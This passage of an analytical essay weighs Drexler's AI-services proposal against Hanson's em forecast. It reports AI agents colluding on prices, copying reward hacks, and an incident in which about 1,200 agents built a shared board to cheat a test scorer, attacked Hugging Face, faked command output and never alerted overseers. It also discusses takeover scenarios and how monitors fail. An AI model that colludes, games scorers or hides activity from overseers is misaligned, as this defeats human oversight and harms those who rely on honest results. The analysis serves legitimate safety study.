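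Drexler concedes that competition will force people to hand over some decisions, which he calls tactical. Nobody can steer a defensive missile or trade shares by hand as fast as a computer can, so those who insist on human control may lose. Strategic decisions are less urgent and have higher stakes, and what counts as success is often less clear. He argues that people can keep making these decisions without falling behind, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options.

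His example is American nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades even though it provides for an immediate counterstrike. If a leader does have to choose quickly, she can pick by instinct from a list of good options. He expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless somebody removes them by force.

Whether they can do so without falling behind depends on how fast the world changes. Today, the economy grows by roughly 5% between a company's annual strategy reviews. In Hanson's economy, it grows that much in two days. Drexler's claim is convincing at roughly today's pace, but a board that had to reconsider its strategy every two days would soon want software to do it.

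A leader's choice can also become a formality even when decisions come at a normal pace. If a minister can't judge the five options she is given and nearly always takes the first, the system that ranks them makes most of the decisions. Tactical decisions can also add up to a strategy. A retailer that lets software set thousands of prices a day may find after a year that it has become a discount shop without any director choosing that.

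Alexander discussed such strategy services in his *Book Review* of Drexler's report. He imagined them running presidential campaigns, steering large companies and advising governments. He thought that if agents are more effective than services that only give people plans, there will be pressure to build them, and he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed.

### Curing cancer while a rival doesn't wait

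The cancer example shows how much extra work human checks may require. Some people fear that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that nobody needs to assign the whole job to one system. Some systems would model tumours or run experiments in particular laboratories, while others would compare research proposals. Software could describe each proposal's likely effects on people and point reviewers to the parts that might worry them. He notes that law and ethics already require human oversight of much medical research, so he counts that oversight as part of the job.

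McCluskey estimated on Bayesian Investor that the checks would take hours to months. As an example of what they might prevent, he says an unsupervised system could misjudge what people approve of and offer to freeze cancer patients or upload their minds.

How much the checks matter depends on how fast the rest of the work goes. If each stage takes m weeks of work and r weeks of review, a project with reviews takes

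1 + r/m

times as long as one without them. Suppose a cancer project has 20 stages, each with five weeks of work and one week of review. It takes 120 weeks, compared with 100 for a rival that skips the reviews. If better AI and faster laboratories cut the work to half a week per stage, the totals are 30 weeks and 10. The reviews take no longer than before, but the careful project now takes three times as long as its rival. Cancer research can't speed up indefinitely, because cells and patients take time to respond to treatment. Software for trading shares has no such limit.

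Skipping the reviews saves the rival 20 weeks in both cases. Suppose each week is worth $10 million to it, $200 million in total, and a disaster would cost $1 billion. If the rival pays the full cost of a disaster, skipping the reviews is profitable only if they reduce the chance of disaster by less than 20 percentage points. If it pays only $100 million and others bear the rest, skipping them is profitable even if a disaster is then certain. The case for human checks therefore depends on liability law as well as speed.

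McCluskey couldn't think of a realistic case in which the delay would create a strong incentive to use a single agent instead, but he found the cancer example "close enough to be unsettling". He thought Drexler's argument depended heavily on responsible organisations developing powerful AI well before others could, and called this one of its weakest parts. A poorly funded start-up might be more willing to take risks.

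### What companies have handed over so far

The public examples from 2025 and 2026 mostly fit Drexler's distinction between tactics and strategy. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions two companies that let AI set prices. In Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claude authority over prices in a small real shop. Delta Air Lines announced that it was using generative AI to set some domestic fares. Neither company is known to have let the AI decide whether to open a shop or fly a route.

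Anthropic has let Claude lead a growing share of the company's research, but none of it with full autonomy. This shows that a company can hand over a lot of work and still keep people in charge, though not how carefully those people check what they approve.

Two pricing projects and one AI company are too few to show how much authority organisations in general have delegated. Keppo and colleagues note that companies began using language models to set prices too recently for large public datasets to exist. Official policies may also understate delegation, because a manager who stops reading what she approves has delegated the decision even if the policy still assigns it to her.

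The evidence on older pricing software is better. A 2024 study by Assad and colleagues, cited in Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose after both firms in a local market adopted such software, but not when only one did. The firms had delegated a tactical decision, and their customers seem to have paid about what they would have if the firms had agreed to raise prices.

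### Whether rival systems collude

Drexler relies on AI systems to check one another, so he has to explain why they wouldn't cooperate against the people they serve. He argues that collusion is fragile. It is easier when the participants are few and alike, when they meet repeatedly and can see what the others do, and when the plan still works if some refuse to join. His design reverses these conditions by having many different systems propose answers and many different critics examine them. Any one critic could expose a deception. Each system starts without memories of earlier problems and receives only the information it needs.

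Pricing experiments test parts of this argument. Keppo and colleagues had AI agents set prices repeatedly without knowing the demand for their products. Two agents told to value long-term profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. Three charged 36% more, but the excess fell to 11% with four and 3% with five. When one of two agents pursued only immediate profit, the excess fell from 22% to 10%, and when one had less data, it fell to 7%. These results support Drexler on the number of agents and on some kinds of diversity among them. But pairing a larger version of the model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one followed the larger one's prices.

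Lee tested models from four developers in markets with four sellers, who could not communicate. He scored their profits on a scale from 0%, the competitive level, to 100%, the monopoly level. When all four sellers used the same developer's model, Claude sellers reached 79%, Gemini sellers 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers gained nothing, because they raised prices so high that they lost too many customers. Among the mixed markets, only the one with a model from each developer was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

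Collusion persisted in some of these markets even though each seller had a strong incentive to undercut the others. If all four charged the monopoly price of 2.05, each earned 0.20 per period. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 would earn 0.34 per period until the others responded.

By Drexler's criteria, these markets favored collusion, because the same sellers competed in every period and saw every price. An AI critic that reviews one bridge design and keeps no memory of it would have much less opportunity to collude. But a pricing service has to watch its rivals to do its job, so Drexler's safeguards don't suit every service.

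Critics can also fail together without colluding. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of ten AI judges had an average correlation of 0.21. Together the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, which is also what the formula for overlapping experience gives:

10/(1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Suppose each critic misses a particular fault half the time. Ten independent critics would all miss it about once in 1,000 cases, but if correlated errors make the ten worth only 3.5 independent critics, they would all miss it about once in 11. Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

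Critics can learn to be lenient if their checks are badly designed. *PROVE* (2026) describes two agents that check each other's work over ten episodes. An agent may accept the other's work only after reading the complete log, but the log is thousands of characters long and the agents can exchange only a thousand characters. An agent that follows the rule has to reject the work, and then learns that its verdict was wrong because the work was correct. If it remembers this, it has a reason to start accepting work it hasn't checked. Running critics without memory, as Drexler suggests, would remove that reason, unless developers used the same feedback to train them.

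### How cheating spreads by example

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents to study how agents respond when they see others cheat. Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which had the wrong expected answer, so correct code would fail it. Vaid instructed agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Writing such code to pass the faulty test counted as cheating.

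When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code. Of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Even when an AI reviewer rejects a cheat, other agents may see it in the record and copy it. In one experiment, a reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

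Honest agents could reduce cheating by speaking up early. When the record didn't show whether the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, a warning in the team chat reduced the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. In another experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat. Drexler's idea that one critic can disrupt collusion may therefore work only if the critic acts before the system accepts the group's work.

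These agents imitated one another rather than agreeing on a plan. Each could pass its own test without the others helping or keeping quiet. When the cheater posted a message recommending the cheat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, almost the same as without the message. They seem to have copied a method that worked, or assumed it was allowed because it had been accepted. To collude deliberately, they would have to pursue a shared aim and perhaps give something up for it.

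The high rates may not apply elsewhere. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, ran most of them on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and used only programming problems with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This supports Drexler's advice to use different systems, because one such model on a team could report a fault that the others exploit.

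### When agents made a plan together

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 came much closer to deliberate collusion. OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills in environments it meant to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, found in the agents' records. One agent decided it couldn't solve its task legitimately and set up a message board in a shared software store. More than 50 agents posted there within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually used it to help one another cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

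Some agents recruited others to end their own runs early, because this would give the group information about the scorer. An agent that sacrifices its own result for the group is doing more than copying another agent's trick. Agents also faked command output in more than 7% of the transcripts, but the fakes that investigators saw were simple tests, and agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

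Drexler expected large numbers to make collusion harder, but 1,200 agents cooperated. His other conditions help explain how, since most of the activity came from a single internal model, with GPT-5.6 Sol responsible for roughly 5%, and the cheating could continue even if some agents refused to take part. The message board is a bigger problem for his argument because he assumes that developers can control what each system knows about the others, and these agents built their own way to communicate.

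None of the agents alerted OpenAI, and only a handful considered it, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them would stay silent would have been about one in 170,000. Either the agents were extremely unlikely to report the others, or their decisions were far from independent. Adding another thousand copies of the same model would have helped little, but a single monitor built on a different model and able to contact a person directly might have helped more.

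## Why the two forecasts see different dangers

In Hanson's forecast, biological humans depend on ems to respect their property and leave them alive. In Drexler's forecast, people control the AI services, so the main dangers come from what people do with those services and from agents they build with them. Neither Hanson nor Drexler expects one machine to take over the world suddenly. Hanson doesn't because he thinks progress comes in small steps at many firms, so no project gets far ahead. Drexler thinks an open-ended superintelligent agent could be catastrophic, but he thinks people can have equally capable services first and use them to prepare.

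### Why ems might leave humans alone

Hanson suggests that humans might become like today's retirees, whom working people rarely kill or rob. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson calls this "a reasonable hope" if ems rely on the same legal, financial and political systems as humans, or on closely connected ones, and keep many direct social ties to humans.

Hanson states the argument in a few lines. Spelled out, it has five steps:

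1. Humans own most of the capital at the start of the em era.
2. Ems own things as well. A clan has savings and shares in firms, and it needs to stop other clans from stealing copies of its members.
3. Ems therefore want courts that protect owners, including owners who are too weak to protect themselves.
4. If ems seized human property, every weaker clan would learn that it could no longer rely on the courts. Clans would then invest less and spend more on guards.
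5. Early ems remember being human and have human friends and relatives, so many of them would object to a seizure.

Hanson's assumption that ems are copies of people supports most of these steps. Ems also expect to retire. A retired em lives on savings and runs too slowly to keep up with politics, so working ems have a personal reason to want slow owners protected. An AI service has no savings, relatives or old age, so the argument doesn't show that people would be safe from AI services or the agents people build with them.

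Hanson relies on law and payment rather than shared values. The philosopher David Chalmers described an ideal in which people could prove that AI systems, and any systems those systems created, would always have certain benign values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson answers that it would be far easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones, under contract, to preserve particular loyalties. A commenter doubted this would work, because property is only a social and political convention.

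What ems would gain from a seizure depends on how much humans still own. Suppose the economy doubles every month and the human share of wealth falls from 90% to 22.5% after one year and 5.6% after two, as in the earlier example:

| When ems seize everything | Human share | Ems' wealth multiplies by | Time to gain as much from ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 10 | 101 days |
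| After one year | 22.5% | 1.29 | 11 days |
| After two years | 5.6% | 1.06 | 2.5 days |

If ems seized humans' wealth and this stopped growth for two weeks, they would be poorer a year later than if they had left humans alone. But a kilo-em experiences 11 days as 30 years and may not want to wait that long. The temptation to seize wealth is greatest at the start, when ems are few and humans still run the governments.

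### How long that protection would last

A weak group can lose its property even where the law protects most owners well. In the nineteenth century, American settlers had courts for disputes among themselves while their government took land from Native Americans. Few settlers concluded that their own farms were at risk, because everyone could see which group was losing its land. Biological humans would be just as easy to single out, so the fourth step of the argument works only if ems see humans as fellow owners. This gives a practical reason for Hanson's advice to mix human and em institutions, since ems could more easily cut off humans who had separate banks and courts.

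Caplan's objection on Econlib is about time. Ems live through millennia in one human year, so he argues that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance over a human year would be around 40%. If p is the chance in each generation and n is the number of generations, the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If p is 0.005, Caplan's figure requires about 100 generations a year, or one every ten subjective years for kilo-ems. If a generation lasts 25 subjective years, there are 40 a year and the chance over one year is 18%. Over two years, the chance is 33% with 25-year generations and 63% with Caplan's ten-year generations.

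The 0.5% is only an illustration, and the formula assumes that each generation faces the danger anew. If most of the danger comes from a few events, such as a war between em cities, extra subjective time adds less danger. But the more time ems have to change their laws, the less we can infer from today's laws about how ems will treat humans.

Hanson replied that Caplan was reading more reassurance into his argument than he could offer. Even if humans survive the year or two of the em era, Hanson can say little about what happens afterwards. This concedes most of the objection, because a 30-year-old who retires on em investments would hope for another 50 years of safety, and Hanson's argument covers only the first two.

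Humans could also die in a conflict that had nothing to do with them. Hanson expects the poverty of ems to make war more likely and their maturity to make it less likely. He also expects large em cities to lead to fewer small wars but more big ones. Ems, unlike biological humans, can have backup copies, so they need not fear death in a war, though they would still fear the destruction.

### Clans whose members die for one another

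Hanson's retiree argument assumes that ems need courts to deal with one another. A clan whose members trusted each other completely would need courts less. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour such clans. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related ems whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

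He thinks a superorganism might produce several times as much on short tasks by always restarting a rested copy, as in Alexander's example of the surgeon. It could also test one copy's loyalty exhaustively, make as many more as it needed, and delete each one before experience changed its values. Ems who cared about their own survival would resist all of this. In a market where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid these ems for computers.

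Shulman worries most about what such groups could do with power. He imagines two countries, each able to destroy the other by striking first, though the attacker would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary people would regard that loss as a disaster, but a superorganism could treat it like the deletions it carries out every day and replace its dead as it built new hardware. At Hanson's rate of growth, its population would recover in a little over three months.

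A ruler could also staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with copies of one loyal em, perhaps with an officer for every resident. Regularly replacing each officer with a fresh copy would keep their loyalty from changing. Shulman says such a system could produce permanent totalitarian rule, but could equally enforce a liberal constitution or a treaty against dangerous weapons. Inspectors from rival clans could work in joint teams, with safeguards to stop them from carrying secrets home. He therefore thinks superorganisms make a single bad ruler more dangerous but reduce the danger of uncontrolled competition.

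Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain. Families and teams share values more than nations do, and large winning organisations achieve much less loyalty than small ones. A clan that kept returning to a single master copy would innovate less, because no one can merge what its members learn in different jobs. Property and contracts can provide most of the same benefits with fewer drawbacks. For example, an em can agree before it is copied that the copy's life will end when the copy can no longer pay for its hardware. Hanson concludes that em organisations might be somewhat larger than ours, but sees no reason for them to grow to the size of a civilisation.

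This is a good answer to the idea of one superorganism running the whole economy, because millions of different jobs reward different kinds of experience. It is less convincing for Shulman's police force, since police work is fairly uniform and a dictator values loyalty more than innovation. Hanson himself expects rulers to put short-lived copies of themselves in sensitive posts. Humans who relied on em courts would then also rely on whichever clan controlled the police.

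### Can one AI project overtake the rest?

Hanson applies his belief in gradual progress to all kinds of AI. In a post that Liron Shapira quotes and disputes in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson grants that some AI ventures would suffer the equivalent of a coup, but he thinks humans as a whole would do fine if each venture were only a small part of the world, as firms are today. He also thinks that a transition lasting about a decade would leave plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal problems.

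Hanson says that one small project could take over only if a lot went wrong together. The project would have to find an extremely powerful innovation and keep everyone else from using it while it grew. The resulting system would have to coordinate its enormous operations, act as an agent with its own plans, and turn against its owners without their tests revealing this in time for them to stop it.

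If these five conditions were independent and each had a 20% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be 0.03%. Shapira in effect denies that they are independent. He thinks a superintelligent system could build its own economy, so its competitors' actions wouldn't matter. It could also coordinate internally with ease, and would need only a small modification to become an agent. If sufficient intelligence makes the other conditions hold too, the chance of a takeover is close to the chance that one project reaches that level first.

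Shapira also objects to using economic history as evidence. To judge whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would cause human extinction, we would work out what the explosion does. The fact that earlier transformations of the economy took years, while the bomb's would take minutes, would be irrelevant. He thinks we should reason about AI in the same way, from what a superintelligent system could do.

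The example shows that a trend can't rule out an event with a different cause. But physicists understand what a bomb does, whereas Shapira has to argue that superintelligence would work as he describes. He believes that fairly simple programs could plan how to rearrange almost anything in the universe, and asks why it should take long to reach the first one. Hanson complained in the discussion that Shapira appealed only to uncertainty and offered no other basis for estimating how fast AI would progress.

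Hanson also pointed out that Shapira can't use a system's superintelligence to explain why its owners failed to notice it becoming superintelligent. Another participant answered that ordinary carelessness would be enough to explain this. Developers had no good measure of which abilities were dangerous, and no automatic way to halt training when a model acquired them. Hanson replied that businesses watch their revenue closely and would investigate if customers left. But a system that intended to take over would have no reason to drive customers away beforehand.

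Hanson's assumption that each venture is small still holds relative to the world economy. Anthropic is spending on computing and infrastructure at a rate of about $40 billion a year, which is less than 0.04% of world output. But a few developers account for a large share of the world's most capable AI, which is the share that matters if Shapira is right. Hanson also notes that alarm about automation has surged roughly every three decades since the 1930s, and that people who expected it to replace all human labour have been wrong every time. Shapira gives this record no weight because he expects the danger to begin near human-level intelligence. His position is consistent, but years of safe progress before that point can't count as evidence against it.

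### Services first, then agents

Drexler is persuaded that nobody can safely give a broad goal to a self-improving general-purpose agent. But he considers the practical incentives for building AGI agents "surprisingly weak", because AI services can do what armies, companies and hospitals want done.

People may build AGI agents even if the incentives to do so are weak. Services that can develop any kind of software can also develop these agents, and Drexler expects scientific curiosity and long-standing ambition to lead people to try. He thinks such agents will probably appear unless someone actively prevents it, so his argument for safety depends on what the world has ready by then.

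McCluskey, on Bayesian Investor, sees a parallel between Drexler's services model and his earlier work on nanotechnology. Drexler originally described tiny machines that copied themselves. After people worried that runaway copies might cover the world in "grey goo", he recommended factories in which no single machine could copy itself. His services model similarly lets AI improve without a self-improving machine. McCluskey adds that nanotechnology developers had clear reasons to prefer factories, which were safer and had few disadvantages, but that it is harder to tell whether AI developers would gain by building agents.

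### Defences that are ready in advance

By Bostrom's definition, an agent has a "superpower" in a skill such as hacking, strategy or persuasion only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. Drexler points out that the same agent could have a superpower in one world and not in another. A program that could break into any computer in 2019 might achieve little against networks that equally capable AI had spent years securing.

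He outlines four steps towards such a world:

1. AI systems compete to design attacks and defences. The simulations favour the attackers in kind, for example by assuming that unproven weapons work, but give the defenders much larger resources.
2. People build the winning defences before any dangerous agent exists.
3. Surveillance establishes an upper limit on the physical capabilities of anyone who might be a threat.
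4. Security services use enough force or restriction to block those threats, and no more than they need.

Drexler wants these systems to be purely defensive. Many weapons that countries buy for protection today also threaten their neighbours, who arm themselves in response. He mentions that some operating systems already have mathematical proofs of security. But a proof covers only the software it describes, so an attacker could still trick an employee into revealing a password.

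The defences need a very wide margin if a single successful attack would be catastrophic. If they stop 99.9% of attacks, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Cheap AI lets attackers try more often, which is one reason Drexler wants defenders to have far greater resources than attackers.

The political problem seems harder than the technical one. Drexler rejects the idea of one benevolent AGI agent controlling the world, partly because powerful countries would oppose it before it was ready. But the security service he sketches, which would watch everyone's physical capabilities and could intervene anywhere, would probably meet similar opposition. He doesn't settle who would run it, and says his sketch raises more questions than it can explore.

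Timing is another weakness. Drexler acknowledges that fast progress with proprietary tools could put the leading developer far ahead of the others. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and starts to improve twice as fast as its rivals. After a year, it has made two years of progress at the old pace and they have made one, so its lead has grown to 18 months. If the leader then builds a dangerous agent, or has one stolen, the rest of the world may have no comparable system to stop it.

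Drexler also suggests a way to recover if developers find that their best systems are untrustworthy. They could return to earlier saved versions and have many systems compete to produce the shortest program that can still learn a wide range of tasks. The winning program would have no room for knowledge of geography or psychology, or for a plan against its developers. They would then train it separately for each task. This approach suits specialised services better than today's general models, which are useful because of the broad knowledge that the competition would remove.

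### Dangers that remain if services work

Section 14 of Drexler's report has the title "The AI-services model brings ample risks". Apart from the disruption of jobs, business and privacy, he names four dangers:

- Someone may use development services to build a dangerous AGI agent, by accident or on purpose.
- Bad actors may use ordinary services to do harm. A system that finds security flaws for a bank can find them for a thief.
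- Companies may sell products that people enjoy and that harm them. Drexler's examples from 2019 include AI that made games more addictive and tuned messages for appeal without regard to truth.
- Several services working together may start to behave like an agent although nobody designed one.

An example of the last danger would be a news site that uses one service to write headlines, another to count clicks, and a third to order more of whatever people clicked on. Each service has a bounded task, but together they pursue attention without limit. Drexler thinks predicting such effects will take theories of agents as well as good engineering. He thinks a particularly hard problem is how to deal with people who deliberately build adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

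Seductive products may be the hardest of these dangers to regulate, because people who enjoy a harmful product may oppose attempts to take it away, whereas a bank that loses money to thieves wants protection. Drexler says the problem raises "potentially intractable questions" about values and policy. The problem follows from his assumption that services do what customers ask.

McCluskey was about 50% confident that AI services plus normal vigilance by developers would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe from AI. He saw the model as a way to gain time. It would reduce the risk that the first powerful AGI conquered the world, and keep AI correctable until it was somewhat beyond human level, when people would have more intelligence to apply to a permanent solution. He also proposed a warning sign that would tell experts the risk was high and something was wrong with Drexler's model, which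 was developers having to give their systems broad goals to compete.

### What would count as a loss

If the em era ended with no biological humans and trillions of ems, Hanson would regard those ems as our descendants. He compares readers who dislike the em world to parents considering disowning their children, and asks them to first try hard to see that world from the ems' point of view. He thinks the em world does well when judged by how warm and moral its residents are, or by how many creatures find their lives worth living. He expects most ems to be glad to exist, partly because productive people tend to be happier.

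Caplan, on Econlib, thinks this makes sense only if ems are literally conscious. If they aren't, the death of every biological human would leave a world with nobody in it. Bostrom, in *The Future of Human Evolution*, worries instead that even if early ems are conscious, competition could gradually eliminate every form of being we care about. Hanson's answer works better for the early ems, who still think and feel much as people do, than for whatever replaces them.

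Caplan also doubts that ems would have good lives, and asks why their creators wouldn't use pain to motivate them. Hanson replies that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical labour, and that nobody would expect torture to make today's most productive people more productive. Caplan answers that those people are free to quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists, who weren't, worked fast in fear of death. An em's owner would also know from other copies exactly how much it could produce, and could punish any shortfall precisely. Hanson's judgement about em lives therefore depends heavily on whether ems can leave a job.

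A separate question is whether ending a copy made for one short task is a death. A computer that runs kilo-ems one after another, each on a task of one subjective hour, ends about 8.8 million copies a year. Seven such computers would end about as many copies each year as there are human deaths worldwide. If these endings are deaths, they are a catastrophe far larger than any war, but they may be no problem at all if each is like forgetting an hour, which is how Hanson expects ems to see it.

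Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies. He notes that the question covers an em's successors but not its siblings. The traveller's copy remembers everything up to the journey, whereas nobody remembers a spur's last hour after it ends.

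The ems' own opinions may not settle whether deletion harms them, because employers would choose people who don't mind being deleted, and those people would be calm about it even if it was harmful. Consent helps more, because an em who agrees to a short life before being copied has at least made a choice, although the copy may feel differently when that life ends.

Drexler says that some AI systems, including emulations of particular people, would deserve to be treated as persons, and that denying them this risks grave harm. Some people have suggested that a world with superintelligent AI could be secure only if it enslaved, stunted or banned computational persons. He hopes that good security services would make this unnecessary, so that biological and computational persons could live under the same laws.

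Drexler considers "mind crime", Bostrom's term for wronging minds inside a computer, perhaps the most difficult moral problem here. One example is creating conscious simulations of people to study their reactions and then deleting them. Drexler thinks AI services offer great scope to avoid mind crime, because a system can solve hard problems without being a mind. An employer of ems can't avoid it this way, because emulated minds do the work.

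However, saying that a system "need not be a mind" leaves open the possibility that it is one. Drexler also wants AI to predict in detail what people would approve of. The more closely a system imitates a person to make these predictions, the harder it is to be sure that it isn't a mind. He says these predictive models are not rational agents, but a system that isn't a rational agent might still have experiences.

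### Misalignment and misuse in 2026

AI is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By the summer of 2026, Anthropic called the risk low. Its *Risk Report* (2026) bases this judgement on eight claims, including that the models probably don't have strong hidden abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment would probably have been noticed. The report also lists ways the claims could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

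METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, attribute this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. If limited capabilities keep the risk low, it will rise as the models improve unless the safeguards improve too. The review also describes Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but removed nothing.

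The models are improving quickly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This casts some doubt on Hanson's expectation that ordinary testing will reveal problems in time. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI might try to undermine human control. Developers report good scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on the tests.

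Cotra also reports some of the vigilance that McCluskey hoped for. After a series of misalignment incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed part of their training to improve safety. But McCluskey's alarm, which would go off when developers switch to broad goals, would have missed one of those incidents. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had bounded tasks, and their most common aim was to learn how a test would score them. The incident also weakens Drexler's argument that bounded tasks give a system little reason to seek power or resources.

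Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a much more urgent warning in November. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes him as saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world as humans do now, and a person trying to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military. He put the chance of a takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin 2026).

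In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano estimated a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year. If a takeover requires such a system, and his takeover estimate assumes the same pace of development, the two estimates imply that the system would take over about 30% of the time. These are one expert's judgements, and a year without a takeover would barely test them, because that outcome is only 1.1 times as likely under a 1% forecast as under a 10% forecast.

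Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano thinks an AI system attempting a takeover could recruit human allies and turn people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether AI, the government or a technology company was to blame. Hanson expects a world of many competing firms and cities to be hard for any one system to capture, but in Christiano's scenario the system exploits those rivalries. Drexler's defences would have to identify an attacker that hides behind human disputes.

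Christiano also told Patel that developers should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he said, China might steal a superintelligent system, and a careful developer could no longer risk slowing down. Hanson expects ems to guard against the theft of minds for a related reason. The possibility of theft undermines Drexler's assumption that responsible organisations will have powerful AI well before anyone else. McCluskey considered this assumption one of the weakest parts of Drexler's case.

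Christiano doesn't think any single current method gives better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. He hopes that AI will find a solution while it is rapidly improving. In his account, AI that can help with the problem and AI that is dangerous could arrive within months of each other. Drexler also hopes for help from AI, but he wants people to have superhuman advice and working defences before they face a superintelligent agent.

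Misuse is already widespread. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. According to the centre, the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Drexler was right that bad actors would use ordinary services and that defenders could have the means to stop them. But he assumed people would put the defences in place before the attacks came, and many victims had not.
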